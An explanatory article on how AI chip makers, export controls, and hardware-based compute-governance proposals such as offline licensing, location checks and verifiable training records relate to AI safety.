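# The role of hardware and semiconductor firms in AI safety

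## What chip firms make and how it bears on AI safety

Semiconductor firms design and make the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Four American firms, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, sell such chips and take part in the debate over how to keep advanced AI safe. Between them, they publish research and free software, build security features into their products, sign voluntary commitments and argue with governments over what the law may require of chips. Most of the public debate concerns Nvidia, which sells far more AI chips than the other three.

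In the wide sense needed to discuss the dispute over chips, AI safety means preventing four kinds of harm. The first is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. The third is theft, in which someone copies a model, along with any dangerous abilities it has, and runs it without its developer's safeguards. The fourth is failure in ordinary use, such as a car's driver-assistance software not recognising a cyclist.

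### Training and inference

An AI model consists mainly of parameters (or weights), numbers that determine its output for a given input. Large models have hundreds of billions or more. In training, the developer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this a vast number of times. A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips for months.

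Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, with its parameters fixed. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of them, so inference can end up using more chips than training did. In much current training, a model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so a chip built for inference can do part of the work of training.

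Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, handles a few streams of instructions very fast. An AI accelerator carries out many thousands of multiplications at once. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts how chips named for graphics came to be used for AI. Nvidia's founders set out in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games, and drawing images requires the same sort of parallel arithmetic as AI. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI. People in the field call the computing power used for training and inference "compute".

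### From design to laboratory

An accelerator passes through many companies before it trains anything. AMD's current one, the MI455X, makes a convenient example.

AMD designs the circuits and provides the software that lets programmers use them. Like Nvidia and Qualcomm, it owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) handles fabrication, which means printing the circuits onto silicon wafers. According to Converge Digest, AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors, spread over 12 small pieces of silicon from TSMC's 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and send it data fast enough to avoid delays. Each MI455X carries 432 gigabytes of this memory. Packaging then joins the silicon and memory on one base so that they work as a single component.

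Factories, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand, ABC News notes, and together they limit how many accelerators can be made. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 that the company was working with suppliers to secure enough of each (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). When orders exceed supply, a chip designer has to decide which customers to serve first.

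Server makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro build the accelerators into servers and the servers into racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data centre. AMD's rack, Helios, holds 72 accelerators. AMD describes it as a blueprint from which server makers build systems under their own brands, and does not sell it as a product. Cloud companies house, power and cool the racks and rent out their use. They include large companies with many other businesses, such as Microsoft and Oracle, and neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda that earn most of their revenue by renting out accelerators.

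The laboratory comes last. It gathers the data, writes the training software and produces the model. It may also deal directly with the chip designer. AMD reports that its engineers worked on Helios with those of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had systems for several months before deployment so that it could prepare its software.

A chip can thus change hands several times between its designer and its user, and the designer can track some sales better than others. Su said of the very large deployments AMD plans for 2027 that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data centre. A single server sold to a distributor and then to a reseller is much harder to trace.

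### What the four firms sell

**Nvidia** earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres in the quarter to 25 October 2026, as it reported that November. Its current platform, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion of this in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026). The main product is a rack, the NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, links them closely enough that software can treat the rack almost as one machine. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that joins racks into clusters, and Nvidia (2026) lists a separate accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, for inference alone. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, matters as much as any of the hardware, because developers have written AI software on it for well over a decade and moving that software to a rival's chips takes work.

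**AMD** sells the closest rival to Nvidia's systems, a rack called Helios. It combines the MI455X with AMD's EPYC server processors, Pensando networking and ROCm, an open-source counterpart to CUDA. AMD (2026) offers it for training the most advanced models as well as for inference. AMD calculates that a Helios rack has 15% more peak speed than an NVL72 in low-precision arithmetic and 50% more high-bandwidth memory, but the comparison is based on published specifications rather than tests on real work. Kovar names Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the first to run Helios racks. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes sales of ordinary server processors, was $8.5 billion in its third quarter, about a thirteenth of Nvidia's.

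Unlike the other three, **Intel** owns factories. Its strength in AI is Xeon, its line of server CPUs. AI servers need a CPU to direct their accelerators, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) give CPUs much more work. Data-centre and AI products brought in $7.3 billion of Intel's $16.5 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

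Intel has had a harder time in accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's roadmaps examined*, Gaudi 3 has been available through cloud partners since late 2024, Intel cancelled the commercial release of its successor, Falcon Shores, and an inference GPU code-named Crescent Island was due to reach customers for testing in the second half of 2026. Intel Foundry, which runs the company's factories, offers manufacturing and packaging to outside customers, though its $6.7 billion of quarterly revenue includes work for Intel's own divisions. Intel will make its next Xeon, Diamond Rapids, entirely in its own plants, according to TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

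**Qualcomm** mainly makes phone chips, which remain its largest chip business even after the drop in revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). These chips run small AI models on the phone itself rather than in a data centre. The company also sells chips for cars. Qualcomm (2026) reports that its dashboard and entertainment chips are in more than 75 million vehicles. Its Snapdragon Ride line runs driver-assistance systems, whose failure can kill people.

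Qualcomm's data-centre business is new. Qualcomm (2026) describes three generations of accelerator, the AI200, AI250 and AI300, all for inference. It expects samples of the AI250 in mid-2027 and of the AI300 in 2028, when it also plans to release a server CPU that Meta has agreed to use. *Qualcomm Faces Its First Real Data Center Test* (Prior, 2026) reports that the company had begun shipping AI processors for data centres by December 2026. In late 2026, then, a laboratory choosing among these four firms for chips to train the largest models in practice chooses between Nvidia and AMD.

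### Firmware, drivers and keys

A chip firm keeps some control over its product after the sale, because the product needs software that only the firm supplies. The lowest layer of this software, the firmware, starts the chip, sets its speed and power limits, and checks what other software may load. The driver runs on the server's operating system and passes work from ordinary programs to the chip. Firms update both for years to fix faults and improve performance. An update can also change what the chip records or permits, though the owner usually decides whether to install it.

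Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, already has counters that track arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use, and firmware makes the readings available. Nvidia built the counters to find faults. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or limit AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) judges that regulators could use such counters cheaply where the operator cooperates, but rates them the weakest of the metering designs against an operator who wants to cheat.

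A manufacturer can give each chip its own secret key, a long random number fixed inside the chip that the circuitry never releases. The chip can use the key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip, and nobody without the secret key can forge it. The key therefore gives the chip an identity. Remote attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it has loaded, depends on that identity.

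A chip can also use keys to verify instructions from outside. Ansari describes one proposal in which thousands of tiny circuits across the chip would each hold a licensing body's public key and block the chip's essential functions unless they received a permission with a valid signature. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that such designs still needed research and development.

### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods do not need one. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items. Two entries, 3A090 and 4A090, cover advanced accelerators and the computers that contain them, and use performance thresholds to determine which chips are controlled. Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer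 and the use.

Where it does, the seller applies and names all three, and officials refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Some applications face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse them by default. Others get "case-by-case" review on their merits, which BIS has applied to certain Nvidia and AMD chips for China since January 2026.

An export licence determines who may buy a chip, but does not by itself ensure that the chip stays with that buyer. Ansari observes that export controls assume someone can verify the user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, about the smuggling of US chips into China.

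### Four channels and four views

Chip firms affect AI safety in four ways. They do research, such as how to make models resist misuse. They give away tools such as guardrails, which are software that checks or blocks a model's inputs and outputs. They decide which features a chip has. For example, Nvidia's confidential computing makes a model harder to steal by running programs in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and it now covers a whole Vera Rubin rack. Within the limits of the law, they also decide who gets chips by choosing and screening customers and allocating scarce supply.

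Nvidia also develops AI models, including the Nemotron family, and publishes their parameters for anyone to download. It therefore faces questions that people usually ask AI laboratories. AMD may come to face them too, because it has agreed to buy World Labs, which develops models that represent the physical world.

There are four competing views on what the firms should do. The chipmakers believe they serve safety best by making secure products and selling them widely. Advocates of compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling who gets compute and what they use it for, think chips are the best place to check whether developers follow the rules. A third group, strong in the US Congress, thinks the urgent task is to keep advanced chips out of China by law, however many sales the firms lose. Sceptics think chips are the wrong place to govern AI, because hardware controls burden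 honest users, invite evasion and give too much power to whoever holds them.

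## The chipmakers' view that secure products and wide sales serve safety

Chip firms' public statements add up to an argument that selling chips can be a safety measure, though the firms rarely call it one. They say that only a chip's owner should be able to command it, because any other arrangement gives attackers a way in. They also say that other countries should build their AI on American chips, because otherwise they will build it on Chinese ones. Finally, they argue that the people who build and run an AI system should deal with its dangers, because they know what the system is for. Nvidia has made most of this case, and trade associations have added their own objections to proposals in Congress.

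### A chip should obey its owner

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made the security argument in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's normal security checks, and a kill switch lets someone disable the product remotely. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips contain either and argued that they never should.

He was answering both the American and Chinese governments, and Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese. The White House and members of both houses of Congress wanted exported chips to carry location verification, a check that a chip is where the law allows it to be. Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia a week before the post over their concerns about the proposal, according to Reuters' *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*. Nvidia also had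 money at stake. Halted sales of the H20, a chip for China, cut its revenue forecast by roughly $8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

The argument is that a kill switch would create what security engineers call a single point of failure. The chip must carry out a command from someone other than its owner, and it needs some means, such as a secret key, of telling a genuine command from a fake. Anyone who steals the key, or finds a mistake in the circuitry that checks it, can then give the command too. Because a firm repeats one design across many chips, a single theft or mistake could expose all of them. Reber says this would matter in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars, which all contain Nvidia GPUs. A firm can correct faulty software with an update, but a switch in the circuits, which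 Reber calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control", stays for the life of the chip.

Good practice, in his account, is defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest. When researchers find a flaw, everyone hurries to fix it. He cites Spectre and Meltdown, CPU flaws made public in 2018 that let one program read another's data. He argues that a law requiring kill switches would make firms create the kind of flaw they otherwise have a duty to fix.

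This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, and it applies directly to the signed-permission design that Ansari describes. It is weaker against a feature that only reports, such as a location check. A thief who stole the key behind the check might defeat it by making a chip in one country appear to be in another, but the hospital's scanner would keep running.

### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency designed and the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. During a call, the chip also sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police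 with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain the two halves, recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in how the receiving chip checked the access field. The chip refused to decrypt a call unless the field looked valid, but it judged validity by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random fields until one passed. The call would then go through with full encryption, and the police would find nothing useful in the field.

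Reber writes that the flaws researchers found could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. But the flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control without letting strangers listen in. It is better evidence that people can get round a mandated control than that such a control gives power to hackers. Reber's main concern is that an adversary could get hold of the government's means of access. That danger was never really tested, because few people bought the chip and the government gave up the programme.

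His other lesson from Clipper, that government access destroys customers' trust, applies better here. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. It objects to the mandate, which it argues would make American AI products look controlled by Washington and so raise doubts about their security and privacy. The Chinese summons lends this argument some support. No rule or technical requirements existed in August 2025, but the proposal alone led the Chinese government to summon Nvidia.

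### Software the customer controls

Supporters of controls often point out that phones already have "find my phone" and remote wiping. Reber replies that these features are optional and that the user operates them. Nvidia likewise offers software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reporting, which customers run knowingly. Reber compares a kill switch to a parking brake that the car dealer can still apply remotely after the sale.

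This distinction combines two questions: whether a feature is in hardware or software, and whether the owner can refuse it. In Reber's examples, the first answer determines the second, but it doesn't for ping-based location verification, in which a chip responds to a signal and the travel time shows roughly where the chip is.

| Feature | Form | Who controls it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
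| Clipper Chip | Hardware | The government, through the escrowed keys | Decrypting the user's calls |
| Kill switch, as Reber describes it | Hardware | Someone other than the owner | Disabling the chip |
| "Find my phone" and remote wipe | Software | The owner, who may leave them off | Finding or erasing the phone |
| Ping-based location check under a mandate | Software | The owner, under a legal duty | Estimating where the chip is |

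In *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites Reber's own sentence about optional software to argue against him. The group says a ping check could be delivered as a software update and would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but could not reveal what the chip was computing or slow it down. Clipper, by contrast, was designed to give access to the content of private calls.

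That answers the complaint about hardware, but the complaint about consent is still partly right, because a customer who must run a program as a condition of sale hasn't chosen it the way people choose "find my phone". How much this matters depends on what the program can do. One that reports only a rough location imposes little on an honest owner. Nvidia itself now uses monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

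### What the bill would require

The most direct reply to Reber is that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted, does not ask for a kill switch. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version to the House in June 2026. It includes a clause that bars reading the section as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device working outside a set area. The same clause covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity and location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

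The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill when it describes kill switches as explicitly forbidden. A law that does not direct an official to do something may still leave the official free to do it, and this clause also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. After a further study, the Secretary could require enhanced mechanisms, though the study would have to consider whether they introduced new vulnerabilities or reduced performance. Reber's argument therefore does not apply to what the bill itself requires, though it may apply to mechanisms a later Secretary adds.

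That later stage troubles some security specialists. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* focuses on the Senate version, under which the Commerce and Defense departments would examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center thinks this amounts to having manufacturers install a kill switch, which could put lives at risk if the chip ran medical equipment without a proper fallback. It seems a stretch to treat a feasibility study as a requirement. Huizenga's list of things to study omits the phrase but allows any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so some of the worry remains.

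### The industry association's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 on other grounds. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection is about whether location checks would work, so someone who thinks them harmless could still raise it.

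The industry argues that a controlled demonstration of location checks is weak evidence that they would work on tens of millions of chips around the world, or against smugglers trying to fool them. Many data centres are cut off from the internet ("air-gapped"), so the chips inside cannot respond to an outside signal. A company barred from buying chips can also rent them remotely, which no location check would catch because the chips never move. Industry groups want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test the technology first, and they want Congress to give export enforcement more money before writing technical requirements into law.

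Air-gapped sites could still comply with Huizenga's version, which accepts on-site audits and attestations from trusted American companies. On testing, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains that the associations will not accept the checks until someone has proved them at global scale, which nobody can do without deploying them. The point about renting is harder to dismiss. It shows that a location check would be insufficient, but the check could still be useful.

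Nvidia's engineers may also be more confident than the association. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America reports his version of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account relies on his memory. It does not necessarily contradict the association, because engineers can be sure they can build a feature without being sure that it will withstand a determined smuggler. Still, if Foster's memory is right, "potentially infeasible" is a poor description of the simplest kind of check.

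### Selling American chips abroad

Jensen Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be free to compete in China. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He explained his reasoning in prepared remarks for a House interview on 1 December, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He argued that if American firms cannot sell in China, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, gets a protected market that it can use to build scale, improve its technology and spread its standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

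The argument is stronger for chips than for most goods because of software. CUDA ties programmers to Nvidia's chips, and programmers who spent years writing for Huawei's chips would become tied to Huawei in the same way. A market lost for a few years could therefore stay lost for much longer.

Two days later, Huang put a more limited version to the Senate Banking Committee. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) sets out three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country; and open models matter to American innovation. Under questioning, he said that new generations of chips should go to American companies, but that with "the older generations, we should let American companies go around the world to compete" (IANS, *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first*,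 2026). He called the older technology far inferior to what the United States has, and added that foreign sales produce tax revenue, which pays for the military.

The senators were not persuaded. Katie Britt of Alabama asked for a yes or no on whether this meant sales to China, and Huang said it was "more nuanced than that". Kevin Cramer of North Dakota thought the opposite of Huang, that selling American technology to China helps China compete. Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked whether the Pentagon should decide when a chip is old enough to export. Huang said only that there were "always trade-offs" and that he would support and comply with whatever policy the government set.

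Moreno had found a real gap, because "older" is relative to Nvidia's own catalogue. A rule based on generations loosens each time Nvidia releases a new generation, however capable the previous one is. A fixed performance threshold, such as those in the current export rules, doesn't loosen this way, but it becomes stricter relative to the newest chips as technology advances.

Beijing has also helped to protect the Chinese market, so American permission alone would not restore Nvidia's share of it. Washington had allowed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia accelerator, under licence and with a 25% tariff. EconoTimes notes that Chinese restrictions then left Nvidia unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered, and in the quarter to 26 July shipments to customers based in China came to less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) adds that China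 withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. In November, during a brief period when Huang was out of office, Nvidia stopped the sales altogether. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% three or four years ago to "practically zero". An analyst at Hutong Research, an advisory firm, put the share at 55% for 2025, which would make much of the fall very recent.

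Kok and colleagues report evidence on both sides of whether Huawei and its Chinese rivals can use the opening. Analysts expect the latest American curbs to turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority, as Huang predicts. But SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at 98% of capacity, and some buyers face waits of more than a year. Chinese suppliers will benefit less from a protected market if they cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

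Even if Huang is right about all of this, he mostly leaves his listeners to work out how American market share would make AI safer. His reasoning is presumably that the United States can influence AI that runs on American chips, because its firms fix the security holes, its officials can attach conditions to sales, and its standards spread with the product. This argument for wide sales is in tension with the argument for chips that obey only their owners, since the more fully a buyer controls a chip, the less its maker or the maker's government can do after the sale. They keep some influence through updates, technical support and the prospect of future supply, but only over customers who want to keep buying.

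### Safety in the model and the product

Reber's list of machines that contain Nvidia GPUs also includes DNA sequencers, television broadcasting systems and casino games. A failure has different consequences in each, and a chip cannot detect whether the grids of numbers it multiplies come from a tumour scan or a slot machine. The scanner's maker knows how the chip is being used, so it can test the scanner on patients' images, decide when a doctor must confirm the result, and answer to a medical regulator. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer is better placed than AMD or Intel to decide which requests it should refuse. On this view, the chip firm should supply secure hardware and useful tools, including guardrails, and leave the final judgement to whoever builds the product.

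Huang's support for open models fits this division of labour. In his Senate statement, he said that such models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security. Researchers who have a model's parameters can run tests that a company's public service would not allow. But anyone else who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to drop its refusals, or run it without guardrails.

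The division of labour between chip firms, which supply safety tools, and developers, which are responsible for using them, is weakest when a developer intends harm. It works for a hospital supplier or a bank, which wants a safe product and will use whatever tools help. It does nothing about a developer who wants a model for attacking computer networks, since that developer controls the application and will leave the safeguards out. It also depends on the chip firm and the developer being different companies. For Qualcomm's driver-assistance systems and Nvidia's Nemotron models they are the same, so the developer's responsibility falls on the chip firm.

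## The compute-governance view that chips are the place to check rules on AI

Advocates of compute governance expect governments to need some way of checking what the developers of the most powerful models are doing, both in their own countries and in rival ones. They focus on chips because even a developer who means harm and leaves out every safeguard needs accelerator chips to train a powerful model, and they think outsiders can count and withhold chips more easily than any other part of the process. They therefore want chip firms to go beyond making secure products and build chips that can provide proof of how their owners used them and, in some designs, stop working when permission expires.

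### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the argument, which rests on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A data centre of the type OpenAI used to train GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and multiply by their speed. Finally, only a few firms produce it. TSMC fabricates most of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%.

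Data and algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A finished model is also a file that people can copy, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips, so an inspector has little hope of finding every copy after a leak or theft. Sastry and colleagues therefore want checks on training as well as on use. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons for much the same reason.

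Counting chips shows who could train a powerful model, but not what they are training. A model for designing medicines and a model for breaking into networks can run on identical hardware. Export controls can't distinguish between such uses either. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, which harms American firms and encourages other countries to build supply chains without those firms. They propose "on-chip governance", in which security features on the chip help enforce the rules.

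Sastry and colleagues are more cautious about enforcement through hardware, which they call "highly speculative" and present as a direction for research. Their caution is fair, because the engineering needed to enforce rules through chips is mostly unfinished, whereas the case for counting chips rests on facts about factories and power supplies.

According to Ansari, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "Fixed Set" design that would limit how chips connect. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a group of chips approved in advance, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that controlling a cluster's connections could help prevent theft of a model's parameters. But Ansari found no study of what speed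 limit would stop the largest training runs and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

### Offline licensing

RAND and CNAS also proposed offline licensing, in which a chip can do a fixed amount of work before it needs a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that a firm could deliver as a firmware update.

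Suppose the last licence a chip used was number 12. The owner applies for another, and the regulator issues number 13, a small file that gives the chip's identity, an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations) and the regulator's signature. The firmware checks four things:

- the identity in the file matches the chip
- 13 is higher than any licence number the chip has used
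- the allowance is a sensible figure
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware

The chip then records licence 13 as used and adds the allowance of 10^15 cycles to a meter. At an assumed two billion cycles a second, this lasts about five days and 19 hours. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds licence 14. The scheme is called "offline" because the owner can carry the licence file into an air-gapped data centre by hand.

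An owner who could erase the chip's memory of past licences could use number 13 for ever. Petrie suggests recording each licence in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At the speed assumed above, a chip running all year needs about 63 licences, so 100 spare fuses, at one per licence, would last 19 months. To make them last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. A chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugged the chip would need unused licences to run it again, but each of these longer licences would run it for about 18 days.

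Old firmware is another weakness. If a manufacturer signs a flawed release, chips that aren't updated can keep running it indefinitely. Petrie accepts that a firmware design cannot withstand every physical attack, and aims to make attacks too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. He judged from public documentation that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, and estimated that a robust version of the design might take six months to develop.

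Petrie would have a regulator decide who gets a licence and the chip firm's servers deliver the licence files. He would not let the firm decide, because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Unlike the kill switch Reber describes, this arrangement does not let anyone stop a chip at once by sending a command. But a chip still stops if someone other than the owner lets its licence run out, and a hospital scanner could fail this way.

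### Training records that an inspector can check

An offline licence determines whether a chip runs, whatever it is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to examine training after the event without stopping any chip. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained in 2022.)

The firmware would pause the chip at random moments and copy the portion of the model's parameters in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will produce, and store the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and periodic copies of the parameters. An inspector would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the hashes, and ask for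 the transcript that led to each one.

The training transcript contains trade secrets, so the inspector would never read it directly. Instead, both sides would use a neutral cluster of chips with no outside connection to repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether the parameters came out roughly as recorded. If they did, software on the cluster could check the transcript against the rules, for example on total computation or the kind of data allowed.

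Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. A company with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 3,800 of them to finish a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations in 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a little under a 4% chance of having taken part and kept a snapshot. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year, or about 64 a month, would give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. Catching a run 13 times larger would take only 60 inspections a year, because it would occupy far more of the chips.

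Shavit assumed a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 operations would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips and falls as the runs that worry governments get larger.

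The arithmetic is sounder than the check it relies on. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method of proving how someone trained a model, and the problem Shavit addresses is harder, because the cheat knows the true transcript and may use large resources to forge another. He leaves a provably secure method to future work. There is also no simple way to tell AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing, so owners would have to exempt some chips from the logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips they submit, and a cheat would train on the others.

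Under this scheme, chip firms would sign only firmware that keeps the records. They would also help governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, since inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design builds the check into the device itself. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

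The guarantee processor would be a small extra chip between the accelerator and everything outside it, with access to all the data and instructions that pass through. It could count the operations performed across many accelerators and sign a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. It could also allow a finished model to run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place.

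A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips. If someone drilled into it, sensors would wipe the secret keys so the device could no longer sign anything. They might also burn fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The device serves a different purpose depending on who may set its rules. At one extreme, the owner alone sets them and uses the processor to prove claims to customers or regulators. Reber would have little reason to object to that. At the other extreme, the device accepts new rules only when a quorum of states has signed them. Each device might also need a firmware update about every three months and stop working without one. This arrangement would prevent any single government from quietly dropping a rule, but it would also prevent owners from refusing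 one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares treaties in which such devices only report, leaving states to punish cheating by other means, with treaties in which the devices enforce the rules themselves. The study favours reporting because it is more stable. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can respond at once, whereas devices that enforce the rules would hold back the victim while it worked out how to disable them.

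It also gives rough conditions under which two rival powers would keep such an agreement. If the present balance of power is worth 1, winning the AI race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing, the choice depends on the risks of a race. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins if catastrophe is avoided, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. A risk of catastrophe above about 11% would favour keeping it. But this threshold depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. A government that valued victory at 3 would keep the agreement only if it put the risk above about 56%.

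No such device can check everything. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them. States would also have to trust that the factory built the device to the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of checking this and concludes that no single one gives enough protection.

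### Off-switches spread through the chip

Firmware licensing depends on a small number of checks, and an attacker who defeats them controls the whole chip. The signed-permission design mentioned earlier, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), is meant to make such an attack harder by building the check into the chip's circuits thousands of times.

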